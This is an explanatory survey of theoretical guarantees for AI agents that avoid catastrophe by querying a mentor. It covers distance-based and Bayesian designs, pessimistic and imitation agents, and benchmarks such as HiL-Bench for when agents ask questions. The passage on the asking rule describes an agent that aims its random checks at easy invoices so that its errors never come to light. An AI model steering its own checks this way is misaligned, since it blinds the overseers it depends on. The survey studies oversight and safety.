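The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions has payoff 1 throughout. The other action also has payoff 1 at the section's borders, but its payoff dips towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the borders, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the next, and the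 agent can only guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

The table shows two cases with L = 1. In both, the agent has asked the mentor in a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest, where it is wrong half the time. The average loss from a wrong guess is 1/(4 × the number of sections).

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sections | 1,000 | 10,000 |
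| Sections with a query | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong guesses | 4,500 | 450,000 |
| Average risk per wrong guess | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |
| Chance of surviving the run | 0.32 | 0.00001 |

In the longer run, each mistake is ten times less dangerous, but the agent makes a hundred times as many. These figures illustrate the reasoning behind the proof, but they are much more pessimistic than what it establishes at any given T, because the formal argument has to allow for bad luck in the random draws and its constants are loose. With L = 1, it guarantees a worst-case regret of at least 1 only when the agent asks less often than about once in 65,000 steps. The theorem is most informative in the limit. Worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the square root of the ratio of T to the number of queries, and that ratio grows without bound whenever queries are sublinear in T.

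The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With too few, the agent has enough queries to ask one in each. With as many sections as steps, each wrong guess adds so little regret that the total levels off at about L/8, which means a survival chance of 0.88 when L = 1. The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of the product of T and the number of queries, which gives 1,000 sections for 100 queries in 10,000 steps, as in the table.

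The mentor in this environment never causes a catastrophe, yet any agent with sublinear queries is nearly certain to cause one as T grows. However, the environment is very strange. It corresponds to an accountant who pays invoices between $4,990 and $5,000, holds those between $5,000 and $5,010, and pays or holds invoices in thousands of other bands with no pattern. The longer the agent runs, the more bands there are. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable mentor, but an agent that can assume the mentor's policy is reasonably simple may still succeed.

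### Policies simple enough to learn

Learning theory has two standard measures of simplicity for a class of policies. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. One example is the class of policies that pay invoices below some amount and hold those above it, with a policy for every possible amount. A single invoice can get either answer, but no policy in the class holds the smaller of two invoices and pays the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

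The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner sees the right answer after each prediction. It is infinite for the same class of payment thresholds, because the adversary can keep picking an amount in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie and call the learner's prediction wrong.

Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result under either of two conditions. If the class that contains the mentor's policy has a finite Littlestone dimension, an adversary may choose the inputs in any way. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must be "smooth", which means the adversary can control roughly where they fall but can't aim at an exact point. With a smoothness parameter of 0.1, for example, a band that covers 1 per cent of possible amounts can receive at most 10 per cent of the invoices.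 This assumption is reasonable for ordinary trade but less reassuring against a fraudster, who can choose the exact amount on a forged invoice.

Ordinary online learning, where mistakes are recoverable and the learner sees every answer, succeeds under these same conditions. By Plaut and colleagues' summary, a class of policies that is learnable without catastrophic risk remains learnable when catastrophe is possible, if the agent can ask for help. They haven't settled whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary chooses the inputs freely.

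### The algorithm

The agent starts with a long but finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it makes a query at random and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently from the mentor.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random, with heavier ones more likely, and takes that candidate's action as its proposal.
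3. It looks for the nearest situation from an earlier query where the mentor chose the proposed action.
4. If there is none within a set distance, it makes a query and does what the mentor shows.
5. If there is one, it carries out the proposal.

Whether a case counts as familiar depends on what the agent proposes to do, so this differs from copying the nearest answer. Suppose a known supplier sends an invoice with a new account number, and the accountant once said "hold" in a nearly identical case. If the agent proposes "hold", it has a close precedent and goes ahead. If it proposes "pay", only invoices she paid count as precedents. The nearest of these has the old account number, and a good encoding places it far from the new invoice, so the agent asks her.

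Both kinds of query are necessary. Suppose the accountant pays invoices below $5,000 and holds those above, but the agent's top candidate puts the line at $5,020. The agent has seen her pay an invoice for $4,995, and the threshold distance corresponds to $20. When an invoice for $5,010 arrives, the agent proposes "pay", finds the $4,995 precedent within the threshold, and pays an invoice she would have held. The distance check would never reveal this error, so the agent could repeat it for as long as it runs. A random query about an invoice between $5,000 and $5,020 would expose it. But an agent that asked only at random would have no protection in unfamiliar situations, where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

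Learning from randomly timed queries dates back to at least 2005, when Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a result about it for one algorithm. In 2024, Russo and colleagues analysed the weighting scheme that Plaut and colleagues adopted. If one of N candidates always agrees with the mentor and the agent queries with probability p, the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(N)/p². With 1,000 candidates and a query rate of 10 per cent, this limit is about 690 mistakes, however long the run.

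### Many steps, few mistakes, small costs

A mistake here is any step where the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The agent acts without asking only if the mentor chose the same action in a situation within the threshold distance of the current one, so by local generalization each mistake adds at most L times that distance to the risk. Additive regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L times the threshold. To make this product go to zero, the designer sets a smaller threshold for longer runs, so that the added risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises.

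The table uses the settings from the second paper by Plaut and colleagues for single-number inputs, with L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 5. An agent that saw every answer would make at most 5 mistakes. An agent that queries at random 10 per cent of the time catches only about a tenth of its mistakes, so it can make up to 50.

| T | Random queries | Expected mistakes, at most | Threshold distance | Additive regret, at most |
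|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,600 (3.2%) | 158 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 (1%) | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The agent makes more mistakes in longer runs, but their total risk shrinks, so the regret is subconstant. In addition to its random queries, the agent asks about unfamiliar situations. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, it can make only about 1,000 of these queries per action in the million-step run before every point has a precedent within 0.001. Wrong proposals lead to some additional queries.

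Within any one run, the total risk never falls. The agent in the last row is more careful from the start than the agent in the first row because its designer knew it would have to run for longer.

That makes the time horizon an important input. Both papers mention the doubling trick, a standard way to avoid needing it, in which the agent runs for a set number of steps and then repeatedly restarts with settings for twice as many. This works well for sublinear regret but less well for subconstant regret, because the risks of the successive runs add up. With one-dimensional inputs and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 for a run of 10,000 steps, and each doubling multiplies it by about 0.84, so the sum over all the runs approaches 0.63. Starting with a run of a million steps lowers this sum to 0.2, but no starting length brings it to zero.

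### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, as a payment agent would be if it avoided paying thieves by holding every invoice. The first paper measures only the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its inputs come from outside, so an agent gets no credit for getting into a good position. In the second paper, published in its final form in 2026, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to environments where each action affects the next situation, nothing resets the agent, and the aim is to earn as much reward as the mentor would. These environments are Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

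The result follows from a chain of three reductions. Each turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder problem, with little or no change.

| Starting problem | Change to the algorithm | Harder problem it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the right action, seeing every answer | Learn only from random queries | Predict it, seeing an answer only after a query |
| Predict it, seeing an answer only after a query | Query when the situation is unfamiliar | Avoid catastrophe |
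| Avoid catastrophe | None | Earn reward without resets |

The first reduction multiplies the expected number of mistakes by T divided by the number of random queries, which is why 5 became 50 in the earlier table. The second uses the threshold distance to convert mistakes into risk. The designer can start from any suitable learner, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the weighted list of candidates.

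The last reduction is surprising because it leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never sees a payoff, so its behaviour can't depend on the payoffs, and the same run satisfies the bound on catastrophe for every payoff function that obeys local generalization. That includes payoff functions chosen after the run that define "catastrophe" as drifting away from where the mentor would have gone.

The proof separates the reward lost by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches from the reward lost by reaching worse states than she would have. Let R be the bound on additive regret established earlier. Each time the agent departs from the mentor's action, it slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next, and over the whole run these changes add up to at most R. So at any step, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states differs from the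 mentor's by at most R. Each step is worth at most one point, so the agent loses at most R per step by being in worse states, or T × R over all T steps. Choosing worse actions loses it at most another R if rewards also obey local generalization. A variant of the theorem drops that condition and instead counts one lost point for each mistake.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why the loss can be that large. If the agent has a 0.16 chance of taking the wrong door at some point in a million steps, its expected loss is up to 160,000 points. So a subconstant risk of disaster becomes a sublinear loss of reward. An agent that meets this bound on expected loss could still lose nearly everything in 16 per cent of runs and nothing in the rest.

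In the final theorem, the bounds on regret and queries both grow roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the input. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and come to need little help in an unbounded world it knows nothing about, where some errors are permanent. Two 2019 results, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, also allowed outside help, but they assumed a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grew in proportion to that number.

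Local generalization becomes a stronger assumption in this setting, where it applies to the probabilities of the next state. Using the mentor's action from a situation at distance D may shift these probabilities by at most L × D. If "pay" and "hold" lead with certainty to different bank balances, swapping one for the other causes the largest possible shift, which is 1. Two invoices that get different answers from the mentor must then be at least 1/L apart, even if the difference between the answers hardly matters.

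### The cost of dimensions

The exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) is less than 1 for every n, so the number of queries always grows sublinearly, but the exponent quickly approaches 1 as n increases. The following figures ignore constants and the other factors in the bound.

| Dimensions (n) | Queries in 1,000,000 steps | Steps before the rate falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3%) | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 178,000 (18%) | 10⁸ |
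| 10 | 534,000 (53%) | 10²² |
| 30 | 800,000 (80%) | 10⁶² |
| 100 | 934,000 (93%) | 10²⁰² |

If the payment agent encodes each of an invoice's 30 fields as one number, then by the formula it would ask the accountant about 86 per cent of the 10,000 invoices in its first year. Over a century, or a million invoices, the share would still be 80 per cent. An accountant with that workload could hardly supervise a second agent. A language model's internal representation of a text usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, compared with 30 here.

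This is because precedents have to cover the space. The agent needs ten precedents to have one in every interval of length 0.1 between 0 and 1, but ten billion to have one in every cell of that width in ten dimensions. The designer can use a coarser threshold to save queries, but then each mistake is more serious. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for environments with infinitely many states where every error is recoverable. That suggests the poor rate comes from the number of dimensions and not from the need to avoid catastrophe.

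The algorithms in the two papers balance queries against regret slightly differently. The 2025 algorithm's query bound grows as T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2). For a million steps in one dimension, that is about 10 per cent of steps instead of 3, but the bound on regret is about 0.01 instead of 0.03, again ignoring constants. The designer can change this balance by adjusting the threshold and the rate of random queries.

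The main theorems leave out constants, which matter at these scales. The appendix of the 2025 paper includes an additional algorithm with explicit constants, for inputs that are a single number. It divides the range into small buckets, queries once in each, and reuses that answer for later inputs in the same bucket. When a bucket has had many inputs, the algorithm splits it in half so that each half gets its own query. Suppose a mentor pays amounts below some threshold and holds those above it, with L = 1 and amounts scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With 31,600 initial buckets and a million steps, the agent queries on at most 158,000 steps, or 16 per cent, and its additive regret is at most 0.004. With a million initial buckets and a hundred million steps, it queries on at most 5 per cent of steps, and its additive regret is at most 0.0004.

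This holds even if an adversary picks every amount, although no ordinary online learner can handle such an adversary when learning a payment threshold. The adversary can still force mistakes near the threshold, but a wrong answer there does little harm.

A recent method with different assumptions also has difficulty with many dimensions. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that labels texts and can either call a costly expert or guess without feedback. For each label, the basic method keeps the smallest convex region that contains all the examples the expert gave that label. It calls the expert whenever a new text falls outside every region. If each invoice were described by two features, three invoices the accountant paid would form a triangle, and the agent would pay any invoice inside it without asking.

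The bound on regret grows only as (log T)^n, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, that is about 14 when n = 1 and about 250 billion when n = 10. The second figure is far more than the number of steps, so the bound excludes nothing at that length. Réveillard and colleagues state that the method needs a time horizon at least exponential in the number of dimensions. For shorter runs, they get a good bound by also assuming that the texts form clusters of a suitable shape. In their setting, too, no error ruins the rest of the run.

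An agent could need fewer queries than the table suggests, for three reasons. First, the bounds are for the worst case. Second, they scale with how widely the inputs spread, so an agent whose invoices resemble one another needs fewer queries. Third, the number of dimensions depends on the encoding. If the 30 fields on an invoice vary in only three independent ways that matter, and someone knows which three, an encoding with three numbers might satisfy local generalization, and the 80 per cent would become 18.

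As a remedy, Plaut and colleagues propose starting from existing data. In their model, the agent starts with no knowledge and learns only from queries, so it must cover the whole space with the mentor's live answers. A year of invoices that the accountant has already processed would supply 10,000 precedents before the agent asks anything. They expect this could improve the bounds considerably, but haven't yet proved by how much. As with the karts in the DAgger experiments, old records would help least in situations the accountant never got into, where an agent most needs a precedent.

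### How far the assumptions hold

The agent has to know a learnable class that contains the mentor's exact policy. If the class lacks that policy and its best candidate disagrees with the accountant on 1 per cent of invoices, the agent makes around 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. With the one-dimensional threshold of 0.001, the bound on additive regret is then 10, which guarantees nothing. The bound gets worse in longer runs, reaching 100 at a hundred million steps.

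A designer can guard against this by choosing a larger class, but this leads to more mistakes and more computation. Plaut and colleagues describe the running time of their 2025 algorithm as "hefty", since it handles each candidate on the list separately. For a class with VC dimension 10, one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the list could have up to about 10⁵⁶ entries. Learning theorists have found ways to avoid such lists in ordinary online learning, and Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that these methods will also work here.

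The agent must be able to measure exactly how far a situation is from its precedents. If every measurement came out ten times too small, the bound on additive regret would rise tenfold, from 0.16 to 1.6 in the million-step example, though longer runs would still lower it. Leaving out important information is worse. If the encoding omits the account number, a forged invoice can be at distance zero from a genuine one, and no value of L satisfies the assumption.

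Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, already exist, but Plaut and colleagues consider it an open question whether they measure a distance that satisfies local generalization. They regard perfect detection as a major unsolved problem in itself, and suggest that future work use a more realistic model of imperfect detection. Bayesian inference, the more common basis for guarantees of this kind, does not use distances but often requires too much computation.

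The mentor must have a fixed policy, which means giving the same answer whenever the same situation comes up. An accountant who becomes stricter after a fraud in March has two policies, and a list of fixed candidate policies may not include a combination of the two or allow a switch from one to the other. The mentor's answers must also depend only on what the agent can observe. If the accountant holds an invoice because of a phone call with a supplier, the agent may see two identical invoices get different answers. Plaut and colleagues list full observability among the assumptions they would like to relax.

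The guarantee compares the agent's risk with the mentor's, so it has little value if she is often wrong. She may also be least reliable in the unfamiliar cases that the algorithm refers to her. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that perhaps the application should be avoided if no such mentor exists. The theorems also require the mentor to be available at every step up to T, so they don't cover an agent whose mentor leaves before then.

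Plaut and colleagues also want to find ways for agents to learn cautiously without a mentor. One idea is for an agent to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. A payment agent might learn from a fraudulent transfer that the bank happened to stop. In the present model, the agent would learn nothing from that event, because it gets information only from queries.

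**The asking rule.** The proofs assume that the rule runs exactly as written. The random queries must be independent of everything that has happened, including how hard the present case looks. Suppose an agent errs on 5 per cent of difficult invoices and never on easy ones. If it makes its random queries only on easy invoices, the accountant's answers always confirm what it would have done, and it never learns of its errors. A designer can prevent this by putting the random draw in a separate program that the agent can't influence. The distance check is harder to separate, because the most convenient encoding of a situation for a language-model agent is often the one inside the model.

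Neither paper reports an experiment. Plaut and colleagues write in the second paper that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and their conference slides list applications to language models as future work.

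## Guarantees for agents that weigh many possible worlds

The distance-based algorithm needs a measure of how far an invoice is from its precedents. An agent can do without one if it keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and asks for help when it is unsure which is true. Each hypothesis, or world-model, assigns a probability to anything the agent might observe next, including its reward. The agent uses Bayesian inference to weight the world-models. After every observation, it multiplies each world-model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

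Suppose the payment agent puts 90 per cent of its weight on an honest world, where changed account numbers are nearly always genuine, and 10 per cent on a crooked world, where thieves often send them. The agent sends a payment to a changed account number, and the supplier complains that no money arrived. If the complaint had a probability of 2 per cent in the honest world and 20 per cent in the crooked one, multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.018 and 0.020. Rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, the new weights are about 47 and 53 per cent. The agent can also keep a weighted list of models of the accountant, and it updates those weights only when she answers a query.

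### Why thorough exploration is fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concerns agents that are guaranteed, in any world a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are. Suppose such an agent tries a plan five times with poor results and never tries it again. Everything it has seen is consistent with a possible world where a sixth try would bring the highest reward forever. The agent must do well in that world too, so it has to make the sixth try. The same reasoning then requires a seventh, and it applies to every plan.

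If one of those plans has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 tries. It avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to carry out any such plan, which for a capable agent would mean that something had crippled it.

The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get near-perfect reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop looking. The result holds without that assumption for earlier agents of this kind. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

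### Mentee, which asks in order to learn

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee calculates how much its beliefs about the world and the mentor would shift, on average, if the mentor acted for the next few steps. It measures this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The larger the expected shift, the more likely Mentee is to ask the mentor.

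The expected shift shrinks with experience. For an action with an unknown success rate, the agent learns about a tenth as much from one more try after 100 tries as from one more try after ten. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its probability of asking goes to zero.

When Mentee doesn't ask the mentor, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. In the long run, it provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. This is the weaker kind of comparison that Plaut and colleagues reject.

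The paper states that Mentee has no overall safety guarantee. Mentee decides whether to ask its mentor based on how much it expects to learn, not on how dangerous it would be to act. If it has generalized badly from past invoices and expects to learn little from the accountant, it can pay a thief without asking.

In a simulated test, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 cells, some of which gave rewards. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It outscored both the mentor and three agents built to explore thoroughly, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

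### Judging plans by the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that is also cautious about the actions it chooses itself. The designer sets a level of pessimism, β, between 0 and 1. With β at 0.95, each step runs as follows.

1. The agent ranks its world-models by weight and keeps the heaviest ones until they hold more than 95 per cent of the total.
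2. It values each plan by the expected reward in whichever of those worlds the plan does worst. Y is the value of the best plan.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. X is what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example from the range between 0 and 2.
5. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its best plan.

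Suppose the honest world has 97 per cent of the weight and the crooked one 3 per cent. Paying a changed account is worth 0.8 in the honest world and 0 in the crooked one, while holding is worth 0.5 in both. An agent with β at 0.95 considers only the honest world and values paying at 0.8. With β at 0.99, it considers both worlds and values paying at 0, so holding is the best plan and Y is 0.5. If X is 0.9, the agent asks when Z is below 0.4, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The agent always asks when Y is zero, because every plan then leads to total failure in some world it considers plausible.

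Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor would, again from the agent's current position, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. Neither result gives a rate, so there is no bound on how many steps this might take.

The safety result reverses the argument about exploration. For any event that has never happened, such as a payment to a thief, the agent's list includes a nightmare version of the real world, which is identical until that event and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the nightmare world from the real one, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, the nightmare world probably stays among the worlds the agent considers, which makes any plan that would cause the event worth nothing. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

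The probability that the agent itself causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the nightmare's initial weight. If w is 1 in 10,000, β must be 0.999999 to lower this bound to 1 per cent. With β at 0.999, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it, but the guarantee has three conditions. The real world must be among the world-models. A program must be able to tell from the agent's observations and actions whether the event is happening, within the computing limits set for the world-models, so a forged invoice that looks exactly like a genuine one is a problem here too. The event must also never have happened before. If the accountant once pays a thief by mistake and the company carries on, that refutes the world-model in which such a payment leads to disaster, and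 the guarantee no longer covers that event.

### What the mentor would never do

The event can also be "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take in this situation". The mentor can't cause this event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that it never happens approaches 1 as β does, provided that a program can tell, within the same computing limits, when the mentor's probability of an action is zero. They see this as an advantage over relying on the mentor to intervene, because she may fail to recognize a complicated series of actions as dangerous even if she would never carry it out herself.

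"Never" is meant literally. In one of their examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin at each step, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. That is good here, because the agent outperforms its mentor. But if the accountant approves one small invoice in 20 without checking it, the theorem doesn't stop the agent from skipping every check, because she sometimes skips the check herself.

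Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to do better than a human mentor on most tasks. Their informal argument is that people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. They also mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Imitating a mentor without rewards

An agent that only imitates its mentor has no reason to turn a rare action into a common one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes rewards and world-models from the design, leaving only models of the mentor. The agent keeps every model whose weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

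| Model of the accountant | Pay | Hold | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so the agent asks about this invoice 30 per cent of the time. If the models all gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

As long as the agent keeps the true model of the accountant, the lowest figure can't be higher than her real probability. If she takes an action 1 per cent of the time, the agent takes it unaided at most 1 per cent of the time. Including the times when the agent asks and she chooses that action herself, the total at any step is at most 2 per cent. The true model stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now its initial weight. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this lower bound is 99 per cent.

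Cohen and colleagues also prove that events very unlikely to happen with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. The result requires that the world and the mentor respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound is strict for events the mentor would never cause but very weak for events that are merely rare.

The limit on queries is also weak. The sum of the cubes of the agent's probability of asking at each step has a finite expected value, so the probability must eventually fall, but the agent may never stop asking. With three actions and the weights above, the limit on this expected sum is about 7 × 10¹⁵, which would allow the agent to ask at every step for about the first seven quadrillion steps.

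In practice, the method can do far better than the theorem's limit. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching the mix he wants. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, or about 4 per cent of the steps where a client needed a restaurant, and no client left. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for the same settings is about 10⁵⁰.

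### Approaching the best performance

An agent that imitates its mentor can't be expected to do better than the mentor. Kosoy (2019) proved in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can approach the best possible performance even when its mentor performs badly. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state she must take a best action with at least some minimum probability. An accountant who needlessly delays paying nine out of ten good invoices could qualify as a mentor if the delays do no lasting harm and she never pays a thief.

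Each of Kosoy's hypotheses describes both the world and the mentor. The agent draws one at random according to their weights, follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on its list gives the mentor zero probability of taking that action, and if so, it lets her act instead. The mentor takes only safe actions, so any action she has a nonzero chance of taking is safe. The agent therefore learns which actions are safe by watching the mentor, and learns which safe action is best from rewards.

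The agent drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a cut-off, η, so that it doesn't keep asking about remote possibilities forever. With 100 hypotheses and η at 0.001, it has at most about a 10 per cent chance of ever dropping the true one, after which its actions may be unsafe. Each query yields some minimum amount of information, which limits the expected number of queries. If the mentor takes a best action at least 10 per cent of the time, that limit is about 46,000, leaving out a constant factor, however long the agent runs. Setting η at 0.0001 lowers the maximum risk to about 1 per cent but raises the limit to about 460,000.

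The designer tunes η to the agent's horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead at which rewards still matter to it. The bound on queries then grows as the fourth root of the horizon, and the bound on regret against the best policy grows as the horizon to the power 3/4. Those rates alone give 10 queries and a regret of 1,000 for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and 100 queries and a regret of 1,000,000 for 100 million steps. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, by a factor of about 1,000 when there are 100 of them. Regret can't exceed one point per step, so with 100 hypotheses the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon passes about a trillion steps.

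| Design | Standard of comparison | Assumptions about the mentor | Safety claim | Limit on queries | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | The mentor, from the agent's current position | Her policy is among the hypotheses | None for the agent's own actions | Probability goes to zero, at no stated rate | Approximately, in a small grid |
| Pessimistic agent | The mentor, from the agent's current position | Her policy is among the hypotheses | Probably never causes an unprecedented event by itself | Probability goes to zero, at no stated rate | Only with very simple world-models |
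| Bayesian imitator | The mentor, from the start | Her policy is among the hypotheses and doesn't depend on who acted before | Events very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely | Sum of cubed probabilities is finite | Yes, if the models are limited; tested on a toy problem |
| Delegative agent | The best policy, from the start | Takes only safe actions, and a best one with some minimum probability | Avoids traps unless it drops the true hypothesis | Total grows as the fourth root of the horizon | Yes, for finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions |

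### The true world has to be on the list

All four designs depend on the real world being among the agent's hypotheses. If it is missing from the pessimistic agent's list, the disaster scenarios on that list are versions of other worlds, and ordinary evidence may rule them out before they can help prevent harm.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the list can be long enough to make the assumption harmless, for example by including every world-model that a computer program can describe. But their algorithm requires a great deal of computation. To plan within 1 per cent of the best value when each step's reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, it has to look about 460 steps ahead. With three actions per step, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ sequences to compare. They accept that the agent is intractable except with very simple world-models, but they hope that approximations will keep its good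 properties and that any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning will help.

A longer list also weakens the guarantees, because the truth starts with less weight. Suppose the imitator's list contains every program of a certain kind, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. If the shortest accurate description of the accountant is 1,000 bits long, its initial weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Since α must be even smaller, the limit on the sum of cubes is more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

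Both papers suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start. If each of her answers ruled out half of the remaining weight on wrong models, 1,000 answers would bring the true model's weight close to 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that this fails when the rival models nearly always agree with the truth. For example, no number of ordinary invoices would rule out a model of the accountant that is wrong only about forged letterheads.

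They also concede that a computer model will never match a real person exactly, and leave approximate matches to later research. They think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if the closest model on its list rarely causes bad events, but they haven't proved it. Kosoy's algorithm is explicit and avoids the problem of endless lists, but someone has to write down a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true one.

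*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the imitator for a different purpose. It considers agents that learn from rewards but incur a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for departing from a trusted policy. Designers often have only an imitation of that policy. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian imitator puts 95 per cent of its weight on a model where the accountant never pays an unverified account, and 5 per cent on one where she does so 40 per cent of the time. Averaging the two gives the payment a probability of 2 per cent. The penalty for always making such payments is then about 3.9 per invoice, which a large enough reward would outweigh. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower of the two models' probabilities, which is zero, so the penalty is infinite.

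The paper summarizes the pessimistic principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". With a small enough α, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the trusted policy itself. However, the agent must be free to refuse to act when the imitator's models disagree, and the paper acknowledges that needing ongoing human oversight could be a significant drawback.

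## Testing whether current agents ask at the right moments

The guarantees so far apply to agents that follow a prescribed asking rule. Many language-model agents have a tool for asking questions but no fixed rule for when to use it, so only tests can show whether they ask at the right moments.

### Scoring questions

Suppose the payment agent handles 100 invoices, and ten of them carry a new account number that only the accountant can confirm. The agent asks about five invoices, four of which are among the ten. Precision is the share of its questions that were needed, here 80 per cent. Recall is the share of needed questions that it asked, here 40 per cent. The F1 score, the usual way to combine the two, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 53 per cent for this agent. F1 stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that asked about all 100 invoices would have a recall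 of 100 per cent, a precision of 10 per cent and an F1 of only 18 per cent.

The agent paid the six changed accounts it didn't ask about. Five turned out to be genuine and one belonged to a thief. With 99 of 100 invoices handled correctly, the agent would score 99 per cent on a test that measured only outcomes, although it skipped six of the ten questions it needed to ask. In a month with more fraud, the same behaviour could lose six payments.

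F1 can mislead too, because it weights missed and unnecessary questions equally. At the earlier prices of $2 per question and $500 per wrong payment, this agent cost the company $510. The agent that asked about everything cost $200, despite its much lower F1.

All these measures depend on knowing which questions were needed. One way to find out is to remove a piece of information from a task and run agents on what remains. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) does this to separate omissions that ruin the result from harmless ones.

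### HiL-Bench

In April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks that strong models could already solve and had annotators put three to five gaps in each. In half the tasks, the agent has to fix a problem in a real codebase, and in the rest it has to write a database query that answers a question.

Missing facts make up 42 per cent of the gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no time limit for "quick". Another 36 per cent are ambiguous requests, and 22 per cent are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. The answers exist only in a hidden list, and the annotators excluded any that an experienced developer could guess. They kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5 per cent of the time, and at least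 one model solved it close to 90 per cent of the time when given all the answers.

Agents discover most gaps only while doing the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not inspect the databases, its recall fell from 61 per cent to 11 per cent.

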